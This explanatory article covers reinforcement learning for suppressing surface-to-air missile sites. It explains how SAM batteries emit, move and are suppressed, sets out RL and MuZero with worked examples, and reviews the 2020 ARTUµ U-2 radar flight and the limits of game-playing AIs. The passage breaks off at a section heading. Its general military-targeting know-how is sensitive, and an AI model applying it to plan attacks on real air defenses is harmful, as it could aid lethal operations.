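# Reinforcement learning for battlefield targeting and the suppression of surface-to-air missiles

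## Air-defense suppression and reinforcement learning explained

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that score highest. The method became famous in the 2010s, when RL programs matched or beat strong human players at video games and Go. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed using the same algorithms in military aircraft and drones. One proposed use is the suppression of enemy air defenses (SEAD), the destruction, jamming or deception of ground-based radars and surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) so that aircraft can operate overhead.

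Interest in reinforcement learning for air combat has grown quickly. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, searched Google Scholar for titles containing both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" and found three for 2017, 48 for 2023 and 38 for 2024. They define air combat as aircraft against aircraft. A missile site differs from an enemy aircraft because it sits on the ground, is often camouflaged, and sometimes does best by doing nothing.

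The war in Ukraine gave air forces a practical reason to care about suppressing air defenses. After Russia's retreat from Kyiv, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, published *Getting Serious About SEAD*. It argued that the Russian and Ukrainian air forces had both lost much of their value over the battlefield because neither could suppress the other's missiles. RUSI's later paper *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia* judged that European air forces would struggle to roll back defenses as dense as Russia's without large-scale American help.

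### Inside a missile site

Most SAM systems find aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the reflections. Bronk (2020), in *Modern Russian and Chinese Integrated Air Defence Systems*, describes the usual parts. A search radar scans a wide area and picks out targets. A tracking radar, or fire-control radar, has finer resolution and guides the engagement. Launchers carry the missiles, and a command post coordinates the rest. In the sequence RFE/RL illustrates, the search radar passes a target to the command post, which orders the best-placed launcher to fire. The launcher sends two missiles, and the tracking radar helps steer them. Crews commonly fire in pairs because two missiles are more likely to hit than one.

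Real batteries vary in layout. The American Patriot uses one radar for detection, tracking and fire control, according to a NATO fact sheet quoted by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Its launchers can stand apart from the radar, and only the control station has a crew, typically of three people, according to the CRS report *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). A "site" may therefore be several vehicles spread over some distance, and hitting one does not necessarily disable the others.

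A radar reveals its position when it transmits. *Flexible, Smart, and Lethal*, an article on American SEAD doctrine, assumes for planning purposes that friendly forces can detect and locate any ground radar that emits. Anti-radiation missiles home on the radar's signal, and European Security & Defence's *stratus symbol* (2025) credits them with much of the American and NATO success against older air defenses. How long a site must transmit depends on the type of missile it fires. Older command-guided missiles need the tracking radar on throughout the flight. Semi-active missiles home on energy that the tracking radar bounces off the target, so they need it on for the last part of the flight. Active missiles carry their own small radar and can finish the flight without help from the ground.

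Crews therefore move and keep their radars off. Bronk reports that modern systems can set up within minutes and be ready to leave within five minutes of an engagement. He calculates that a subsonic cruise missile launched from 400 km away needs about half an hour to arrive, by which time the vehicles may have moved. Serbian crews in 1999 kept their equipment under camouflage much of the time and switched on only when conditions favored them, and they still shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft. But NATO aircraft could usually get in, because a radar that is off protects very little airspace.

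In an integrated air defense system (IADS), sites share what their radars find, and a battery with active missiles can fire at a target that only a distant radar has detected. Bronk doubts that Russia or China can do this smoothly across a whole network in real time. But even partial sharing means that an attacker cannot assume a battery is harmless because its radar is off.

The definition of success against such a site depends on the term used. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) defines SEAD as activity to "neutralize, destroy, or degrade" surface-based air defenses by destructive or disruptive means, so the official American term includes destruction. Bronk distinguishes suppression, which opens the airspace long enough to fly a mission, from the destruction of enemy air defenses (DEAD), which is harder and lasts. If a crew shuts down its radar for fear of an anti-radiation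 missile and a formation passes safely, that counts as suppression even though nothing was hit. A simulator that awards points only for wrecked launchers would record the same flight as a failure.

Militaries can suppress air defenses with jamming, decoys, stealth aircraft, long-range missiles and cyberattacks. Infantry can also do it. According to the Air Force document, Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai fought the Israeli Air Force to a standstill in 1973 until Israeli ground troops attacked the batteries directly. Flying around a site is often the sensible choice, and Bronk expects most air forces to do so where they can, though longer missile ranges and more mobile launchers are making that harder.

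### What "AI targeting" lumps together

Reports on military AI often use the phrase "AI targeting" for three jobs that have little in common technically.

*Recognition* means deciding what an object in sensor data is, such as whether a warm shape in an infrared image is a launcher or a lumber truck. Engineers usually train recognition software on examples labeled by people, so the training process can compare each output with the correct label.

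*Steering* means continually deciding where to fly or where to point a sensor. Nobody can label the correct turn for every second of a flight, because whether a turn was good depends on what happens minutes later. RL handles this kind of delayed feedback.

*Mission planning* means deciding which aircraft goes where, with what equipment and in what order. In the RAND Corporation study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used RL agents to plan highly simplified SEAD missions in which strike aircraft had to work with jammers or decoys. They ran the missions in the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a standard combat simulator in the US Department of Defense.

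RL mainly concerns steering and planning. The two overlap, since many designs combine them in layers. Pierron and Lahire, for example, describe systems in which an upper layer picks a broad action and lower controllers turn it into aircraft movements. Recognition is more clearly separate. A program's high accuracy in identifying vehicles in photographs is not evidence that it can plan a route past them, and an RL agent that plans well in a simulator may have been given every vehicle's position and type instead of having to work them out. Some weapons need neither recognition nor planning, such as the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and dives on a target) that has for decades homed on radar emissions. Bronk lists automatic target recognition, prioritization and swarm coordination as separate technologies that would each make newer munitions of this kind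 more potent.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

*Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. At each time step, the robot decides, based on whether its battery is high or low, to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot.

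In RL terms, the robot's software is the *agent*. The *state* is the battery level, the *actions* are search, wait and recharge, and the *reward* is a number, set by the designer, that the agent receives after each step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

We can compare policies using invented numbers. Each successful search brings in 3 cans, worth 1 point each. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it low half the time. On a low battery, half the searches succeed as usual and leave it low; the other half end in a rescue, which loses 10 points, brings in no cans and returns the robot with a full battery. Waiting earns 1 point and uses no power. Recharging earns nothing and fills the battery.

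The agent tries to maximize the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the first four rewards in a run are 3, 3, 0 and 3, they contribute 3 + 2.7 + 0 + 2.19, or about 7.9. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward; *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such an agent myopic. A myopic robot with a low battery would never recharge, because waiting gives a reward of 1 now and recharging gives 0.

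The *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect on average from a given state if it follows a given policy $\pi$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

Two equations give the values for "search when high, recharge when low". A high battery is worth the 3 points from searching plus 0.9 times the average value of the next state, so $V(\text{high}) = 3 + 0.9\,[0.5\,V(\text{high}) + 0.5\,V(\text{low})]$. A low battery leads to a recharge, so $V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{high})$. Solving these equations gives the last row below, and the same method gives the other rows.

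| Policy | Value with high battery | Value with low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always search | 0.75 | −5.75 |
| Search when high, recharge when low | 20.7 | 18.6 |

The ranking depends on the reward. If the designer leaves out the 10-point penalty for a rescue, "always search" rises to 23.3 on a high battery and becomes the best policy, even though it runs the battery flat and leaves the robot needing rescue.

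All this algebra assumed that the odds were known. RL is for cases where the agent has to find out by acting. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the rule:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q_{\text{old}})$$

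$Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the entry for the chosen action before and after the correction, $r$ is the reward just received, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest entry for the state that the step led to. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate from this step and the old entry, and $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate. If all entries start at zero, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the robot first chooses to wait on a low battery, the entry for waiting rises to 0.5. A robot that always picks the highest entry will then keep waiting as that entry climbs toward 10, and it will never learn that recharging is worth 18.6 because it never tries it.

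This is the problem of *exploration*. The agent has to spend some of its time on actions that look worse, for example by choosing at random one step in ten. Suppose it tries recharging once it already values a full battery at 12. That single recharge raises the entry for recharging from 0 to 5.4, even though it earned no reward itself. Value spreads backward through the table in this way, one step at a time, which is why learning can take so many attempts. For an aircraft, nearly all of those attempts have to happen in a simulator.

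The formal name for such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward function and a discount factor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that "Markov" means the current state and action contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward, regardless of how the agent reached the current state.

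If the robot has a faulty battery gauge, the agent receives a reading that is sometimes wrong instead of the battery's true level. This is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the agent in a POMDP receives observations that depend on the state, but never the state itself. A rule that uses only the latest reading will make mistakes. A better rule remembers earlier information, such as how many searches the robot has made since its last recharge. An aircraft looking for missile sites has the same problem. It may have detected a radar ten minutes ago, but it cannot directly tell whether the vehicle has since driven off or only stopped transmitting.

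If two robots compete for the same cans, each can train against a copy or an earlier version of the other. This is called *self-play*. The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so nobody has to program a series of harder opponents by hand. However, self-play breaks the assumption that the environment stays the same. Each robot's rival keeps learning, so an action that worked yesterday may not work today. Go suits self-play well because both players have the same kinds of move. An aircraft and a missile crew have different kinds, so a copy of the aircraft's policy cannot stand in for the crew, and somebody has to train or write a separate opponent.

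### From Atari to AlphaZero

A table works for a robot with two battery levels but not for a video game, whose screen can show more different pictures than any computer could list. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, replaced the table with a deep neural network, a large adjustable function that takes in the screen's pixels and outputs an estimate for each joystick action. It published a first version of this deep Q-network (DQN) in 2013 and a fuller one in 2015, which covered 49 Atari games. Pierron and Lahire attribute the DQN's success to two techniques that stabilized training. The program stored past experience and learned from it repeatedly, and it measured its errors against a separate, slower-changing copy of the network.

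DQN added learning from raw images, used the same design and settings for every game, and reached roughly human level on many of them. It still had to train from scratch on each game, so nothing learned in one carried over to the next. It also failed badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Random exploration almost never produces such a series. Designers often respond to rewards this sparse with *reward shaping*, which gives extra points for intermediate steps.

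Go posed another difficulty because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, far too many for a program to follow every line of play. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, combined neural networks with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. One network, which first imitated human experts and then improved through self-play, proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. The search used both to decide which lines to play out in advance. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its main addition to the Atari work was the ability to test moves on an internal board before making them.

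In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go entirely through self-play, without human games to copy. It began with the rules and random play, and a single algorithm surpassed the leading programs in all three games. Its search needed the rules to determine exactly which position each move would lead to, and both players could see the whole board at all times.

Later programs relaxed one or the other of those conditions. MuZero learned its own model of a game instead of being given the rules, while AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played video games in which much of the map is hidden. OpenAI Five trained with proximal policy optimization, a method that adjusts the policy directly and limits how far any single update can change it. Pierron and Lahire describe the method as a standard baseline for RL research, and Zhang and colleagues singled it out as a step forward for planning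 against missile sites.

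## The case that game-playing algorithms carry over to combat

Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the U.S. Air Force until January 2021, thought the results from Go and Atari applied directly to war. ELE Times' *The Air Force Flew an AI Copilot on a U-2*, an unsigned article that appears to be his, describes a reconnaissance flight as a game. The program is rewarded for finding enemy targets and penalized for missing them or losing the aircraft, and the rules are the laws of physics. On this view, a program that can learn any game by playing it can learn this one too. In December 2020 the Air Force tried the idea on a U-2 spy plane, using software adapted from DeepMind's MuZero.

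### The advocates' arguments

Roper's main argument was speed. He told the Defense Writers Group (2020) that Pentagon meetings about rival technology often ended with the reassurance that American operators had more experience than their opponents. He thought AI might be the first technology to undercut that reassurance, because it makes decisions quickly. Attention is a related concern. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, air combat can overload pilots until they fixate on one target, sometimes fatally.

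Advocates also want to fly more aircraft than they have pilots for. Sirota (2020), in *Artificial intelligence pilot could soon fly with Skyborg drone*, reported Roper's view that the Air Force was ready to put AI into "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough to lose. Fortune (2024) reported that the service was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed warplanes, the first to operate by 2028, and described Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's ride in an AI-flown F-16. Once a policy works, copying it to another aircraft costs almost nothing. Getting the copies to work together is harder, and RAND studied a small version of that problem in its experiments with jammers and strike aircraft.

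Jamming the radio link can cut off a drone from the remote operator it depends on. A policy that runs on the aircraft can keep choosing actions after the link fails. Defense One connects the growing autonomy of strike drones to jamming. By 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a library of algorithms for autonomous drones under its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment program, according to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020).

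The most ambitious hope, raised in the ELE Times article, is that self-play will produce "beyond-human" tactics that no one has tried, particularly in electronic warfare. The article's model is a Second World War deception in which false navigation signals led a German bomber to land at an Allied airfield. By this argument, software that had practiced both sensing and jamming millions of times might find similar deceptions.

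The fear that a rival will develop the technology first underlies all of this. In the U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, the official announcement of the U-2 flight, Roper said that failing to realize AI's potential would mean "ceding decision advantage to our adversaries". He mainly meant China. He told the defense writers that the flight was only a "starting pistol" and that the United States should have entered the race years earlier.

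Companies now promote this case heavily. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) promotes AI that can "decide, act, and adapt" alongside pilots. It describes Have Remy, a project in which students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School help design and test such agents. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, a 2026 trade-site report, presents the project as a way for pilots and machines to build trust, and describes Vectis, a Skunk Works drone designed to work with crewed aircraft. Shield AI, an American drone company with revenue of about $300 million in 2025, hopes to sell its Hivemind autonomy software for other manufacturers' aircraft. Its chief executive, Gary Steele, told Fortune (2025) that his main concern was scaling the business. The magazine noted that he would first have to convince established defense firms that Hivemind could do more than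 fly Shield AI's own drone.

Of these arguments, only the hopes for coordination and new tactics depend much on learning by trial and error, so they need the most evidence from RL itself. Speed and jamming are reasons to put some kind of automation on board, but a program written entirely by hand would also react quickly and work without a radio. The fear of China is a reason to try RL, but it doesn't affect whether RL works.

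Another doubt in 2020 was whether anyone would need the technology. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, told Breaking Defense that AI had potential in full-scale wars but that such wars were rare. He said it was of little use in the counterinsurgency and patrol missions that had occupied American forces for two decades. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine fourteen months later made that objection much weaker.

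### How MuZero plans

AlphaZero's search relied on exact rules, which a radar operator over hostile territory does not have. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a learned model made up of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The *representation* function, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns the observations so far into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
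- The *dynamics* function, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction* function, $(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$, takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action, as a first guess at which ones are worth considering, along with an estimate of the value.

The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps into the future. The hidden state has to help predict rewards, values and good moves, but it does not have to resemble the real world. A hidden state for Go, for example, does not have to contain a picture of the board.

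The program plans by building a tree of imagined futures, one branch at a time. It starts from the present and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return found so far after action $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the prediction function's initial estimate for the action, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ counts all tries from that state. The factor $c$ sets the weight of the second term and grows slowly as the search goes on. An action scores well if its average return is high so far, or if its initial estimate was high and the search has tried it relatively few times.

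When the search reaches a state not yet in the tree, the dynamics function computes it and the prediction function estimates its value. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that some older tree searches instead estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves from it. MuZero then passes its estimate back along the branch and updates every $Q$ on the way. It repeated these steps 800 times for each move in board games and 50 times in Atari. It then picked a real action, favoring those the search had tried most often.

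For training, the program stores its games and replays short stretches of them. It starts from a real observation, feeds the actions that it actually took into the dynamics function for five steps, and compares its predictions with three targets. The target for the reward is the reward that the program really received. The target for the policy is the share of passes that the search gave to each action. The target for the value combines real rewards with a later estimate:

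$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Here each $u$ is a reward the program observed, and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the search's estimate of the value $n$ steps later. In board games the target is the final result. Training adjusts all three networks together to shrink the total error. The program improves because a search takes more into account than the first guess. Training moves the first guess toward the search's answer, so the next search starts from a better guess.

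Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set records for average performance across 57 Atari games. The main Atari version learned from 20 billion frames of play per game, and a more data-efficient version learned from 200 million. During this practice, the Atari games themselves applied the rules. For a spy plane, the designer has to supply a simulator to practice in, so people still have to write rules even though MuZero's planner doesn't need exact ones.

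Schrittwieser and colleagues also reported limits that matter for combat. Longer searches kept making MuZero stronger in Go, but in Atari the benefit leveled off at about 100 passes per move, which they attributed to a less accurate model. Their dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, and they left chance events to future work. The method also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and the hunt for hidden launchers is a problem of this kind.

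### One radar, two jobs

This simplified version of the problem the Air Force chose uses invented numbers. An aircraft has one radar, and in each short time slot the radar either searches the ground for launchers or watches the sky for fighters. Finding a launcher earns 10 points and a search succeeds 30% of the time, so a search earns 3 points on average.

Losing the aircraft carries a penalty of 100 points, and the risk of losing it grows as the picture of the sky gets older. A search straight after a watch carries no risk. A second search in a row carries a 2% risk, for an average penalty of 2 points, and a third carries a 5% risk, for an average penalty of 5. Watching earns no points but updates the picture. To keep the arithmetic simple, the run continues even if the aircraft is lost.

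Suppose the radar has just made one search since its last watch. Another search is worth 3 − 2 = 1 point and a watch is worth 0, so an agent that considers only the next slot will search again.

Planning ahead reverses the choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best long-run policy is to alternate, which is worth 15.8 just after a watch and 14.2 after any search. The table compares the four possible plans for the next two slots. Points in the second slot are multiplied by 0.9, and the value of everything afterwards by 0.81.

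| Plan | Points in the two slots | Value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, search | −0.8 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Search, watch | 1.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Watch, search | 2.7 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Watch, watch | 0.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

MuZero would have to learn everything in this table from experience. Its representation function would estimate the age of the picture of the sky from recent radar use. Its dynamics function would learn that another search brings 1 point and an older picture, and its prediction function would supply the values 15.8 and 14.2. If 35 of the 50 passes in the tree search went to "watch", training would push the initial probability of "watch" toward 70%.

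As with the can-collecting robot, the best choice depends on the rewards. If the penalty for losing the aircraft were 50 points instead of 100, searching would be the better first move.

### The U-2 flight of 15 December 2020

The software came from the U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person team at Beale Air Force Base in California led by Major Ray Tierney, a U-2 pilot. Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021) dates Roper's challenge to build an AI copilot to mid-November 2020, a month before the flight. The local wing's account, the U.S. Air Force's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020), puts the interval at two months. The team named its program ARTUµ, after the Star Wars droid R2-D2 and µZero, an alternative spelling of MuZero.

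The contractor Booz Allen (2021) said its staff modified an open-source RL algorithm, built two games about sharing and controlling a sensor to train it, and got it into the air in fewer than 40 days. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reported that the program scored points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. The Air Force put the training at over half a million simulated runs, while Roper said more than a million, according to Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications*.

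DeepMind told Kahn that it had not helped with the project or licensed anything to the Air Force, and that it had learned of the flight from the press. The company had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Air Force and Booz Allen did not explain in their announcements which parts of MuZero ARTUµ kept, or whether ARTUµ ran a tree search during the flight.

The mission lasted about two and a half hours, according to Breaking Defense. A major identified only by the call sign "Vudu" flew the aircraft. After takeoff, ARTUµ took over the radar for a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. Its main job was to find enemy launchers, which FlightGlobal notes the pilot would otherwise do. The pilot watched for hostile aircraft, and both jobs needed the same radar.

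Roper wrote that ARTUµ made the final call on whether to use the radar for hunting missiles or for self-protection, "with no pilot override". An Air Force spokesman, Josh Benedetti, said the team had deliberately left out an override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who speaks for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn he saw "a lot of red flags". The reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike, and he thought it was a small step from there to software that directs lethal action.

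ARTUµ controlled only the U-2's radar. Roper compared the design to a breaker box in which the engineers had switched off the program's access to other subsystems. Aviation Week reported that ARTUµ had no control over the other sensors. Those include the passive receivers often used to aim a U-2's radar, so the restriction may have reduced its performance. The War Zone wondered how the radar could have searched for aircraft, since the U-2 does not normally carry an air-search radar, and suggested that its ground-imaging radar might have been used.

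The Air Force described the opponent only as "another dynamic computer algorithm". Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Flies U-2 With A.I. Wingman* took it to be the enemy in the scenario, and the wing's account of objectives met "against the dynamic algorithm" fits that reading. But Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, told Breaking Defense that it was probably an established program searching for the same targets, as a baseline for comparison. Under either reading, ARTUµ did not face an opponent that had learned to beat it. The ELE Times article acknowledges that the team had no "enemy Artuµ" to train against.

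### Roper's claims and the evidence for them

Roper called ARTUµ the "mission commander". The pilot told *The Washington Post* that its role was "very narrow", that it did its tasks well, and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command". ARTUµ had final authority over one sensor, and the pilot had it over nearly everything else. Both descriptions can therefore be accurate, but "mission commander" gives a misleading idea of how much the software controlled.

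The claims about performance are harder to assess. The Air Force announced that the pilot and ARTUµ had shared the radar and met their objectives, and Roper said that the program did its job "faster than people". Neither gave any figures, and the public accounts omit how many launchers the scenario contained, how many ARTUµ found, how many false alarms it raised and how a human operator would have done. Speed alone is little evidence of good performance here, since any computer can switch a radar between two modes faster than a person can. A useful test would compare the quality of ARTUµ's choices with that of a pilot's, or of a fixed schedule that alternates the two jobs.

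There is no evidence of new tactics either. The ELE Times article describes only a mistake that no human would make. Early in training, ARTUµ acted as if enemy air defenses would shoot down enemy aircraft too, and it had to unlearn this. Aviation Week also noted that no adversary was using countermeasures to fool the software. Roper himself wrote that AI was still too easy to trick for use in fully autonomous aircraft, and he told the defense writers that the military now had to learn how to break it.

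The flight was a practical achievement for an organization that often takes years to change an aircraft's software. Within weeks, a team of five, with a contractor's help, trained a published game-playing method in simulation, got approval to fly it, and gave it control of a real radar on an aircraft design that dates from 1955. The team also kept the software inside fixed limits. This supports the claim that game-playing algorithms can be put on aircraft quickly, but not the claim that they fight well.

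Before he left office, Roper told Defense News that ARTUµ had "a really good chance" of entering operations by about the summer of 2021. The Air Force first had to work out how to certify it for use outside tests and run it through potentially millions more simulated missions, including some in which ARTUµ played against itself. The ELE Times article describes plans for a jamming opponent, nicknamed Cetuµ, that would train alongside ARTUµ. No results from that training or operational missions by ARTUµ appear to have been made public since.

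## The case that games are a poor guide to combat

In Roper's argument, the simulator that trained ARTUµ has the same role as the board had for AlphaZero. The main objection to this comparison is that a combat simulator is a set of guesses about a war, and a policy trained in it has to work in a real one. AlphaZero played its matches under exactly the rules it had trained under, so everything it had learned still applied.

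Skeptics argue that games, even hard ones, have several features that make trial and error work well, and that a mission against missile sites has few of them.

| Question | Go | StarCraft II and Dota 2 | SEAD mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do designers know the rules? | Yes | Yes, although the makers change them from time to time | Partly. They know the physics, but not all of the enemy's equipment and procedures |
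| Can the agent see the whole state? | Yes | No, only the area near its own side's units | No, only what its sensors pick up |
| Can play restart at no cost? | Yes | Yes | Only in a simulator |
| Is the score clear? | Yes, a win or a loss | Yes, a win or a loss | No. Opening the airspace, wrecking launchers and saving aircraft can conflict |
| How much experience is available? | As much as computers can generate | As much as computers can generate | Few real missions, plus simulated ones |
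| Are the sides equal? | Nearly | Roughly, by design | No. Aircraft face ground crews with different equipment and aims |

No air force can lose real aircraft over and over for practice, so training depends almost entirely on the simulator, which is only as good as its designers' knowledge of the rules. OpenAI (2019), which built the Dota 2 program OpenAI Five, conceded part of this when it announced the program's best result, writing that the experience its algorithms needed "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

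### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Advocates have a good reply to the row about visibility. In 2019 AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played at a very high level in games that hide part of the map and require thousands of decisions per match. OpenAI hoped that systems able to master such games would be general enough to be useful outside them.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the main building in each other's base, with each player controlling one character. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical match at 45 minutes and about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, the system the paper describes, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months.

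To cope with the hidden map, the program used a network with a memory. It coped with long matches by discounting later rewards very little. Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead an agent looks with a *horizon*:

$$H = \frac{T}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A $\gamma$ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. A skilled agent won more often after the team trained it further with horizons of six to twelve minutes.

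AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, also had a memory. StarCraft II is usually a one-on-one war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and scouts to see what the other is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that they gave the value function information about the opponent's hidden units, but only during training. In one of their tests, agents trained this way won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without the extra information. The finished program didn't need the value function, so it didn't have this information in real matches. The same method could be used for missile sites, because a SEAD simulator keeps track of where every launcher is.

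Hidden information and long horizons do not by themselves rule out RL. But a Dota 2 player knows what every hero can do and is uncertain only about its position and condition. An aircraft crew may not know where a launcher is, what its missile can do, or what orders its operators have. Neither program had to deal with uncertainty about an enemy's capabilities or orders.

Both programs also played under restrictions. OpenAI Five could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written scripts decided what to buy and ran the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI tried to widen the choice to 25 heroes, but after several weeks the program played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, which was not good enough for a professional match. OpenAI did not establish why progress was slow. This result would worry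 an air force, which might meet many types of radar and missile in many combinations.

The game's publisher also kept changing the rules during training. OpenAI's engineers adapted the existing network instead of starting again, and moved it to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG. They could do this because they had the new version to train it in. A military would not be given a copy of an enemy's updated radar software to train against.

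The first version of AlphaStar had a narrower task. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each in December 2018. It played only one of the game's three factions, on one map, and it could see everything in its units' view at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought speed was a large part of these wins, which DeepMind attributed to better decisions. In each win over MaNa, AlphaStar averaged nearly 500 actions per minute or more during its fastest five seconds of fighting. Korzekwa found no clear case of a human doing this in combat, and one professional had won a match with a combat peak of 215. If he is right, those matches are better evidence of software's speed than of its tactical judgment.

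The later version had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It played all three factions on four maps, and its rating put it above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. StarCraft II strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains simply by playing itself can cycle through them without getting better. Vinyals and colleagues had therefore trained a league of agents, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

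### How people beat them

OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams in August 2018, eight months before it beat OG. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. In the longer game, the human team's strategic attacks defeated it.

After beating OG, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, according to Berner and colleagues. That figure counts 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but excluding them only lowers it to 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them. One team won ten of these, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team used split-pushing each time,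 spreading out to attack several parts of the map at once.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit found in hand-written game programs, which is a fair point because thousands of people tried. But one team found a tactic it could repeat, and a missile crew has stronger reasons to look for a weakness than someone playing for fun over a long weekend.

MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live match in January 2019. Korzekwa writes that MaNa exploited the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. But this version had trained for only seven days and was the first that had to use a camera, and Korzekwa suspects that these two handicaps mainly explain the loss.

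The stronger version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players and lost about a third, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Those players had no chance to prepare, because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and DeepMind began switching accounts after some players noticed them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told the magazine that it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

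An average win rate against opponents who haven't seen the tactics before is the wrong measure for an air force, because missile crews who survive one raid will report what the attacking aircraft did, and the next crew will be ready for it.

### What air-combat researchers leave out

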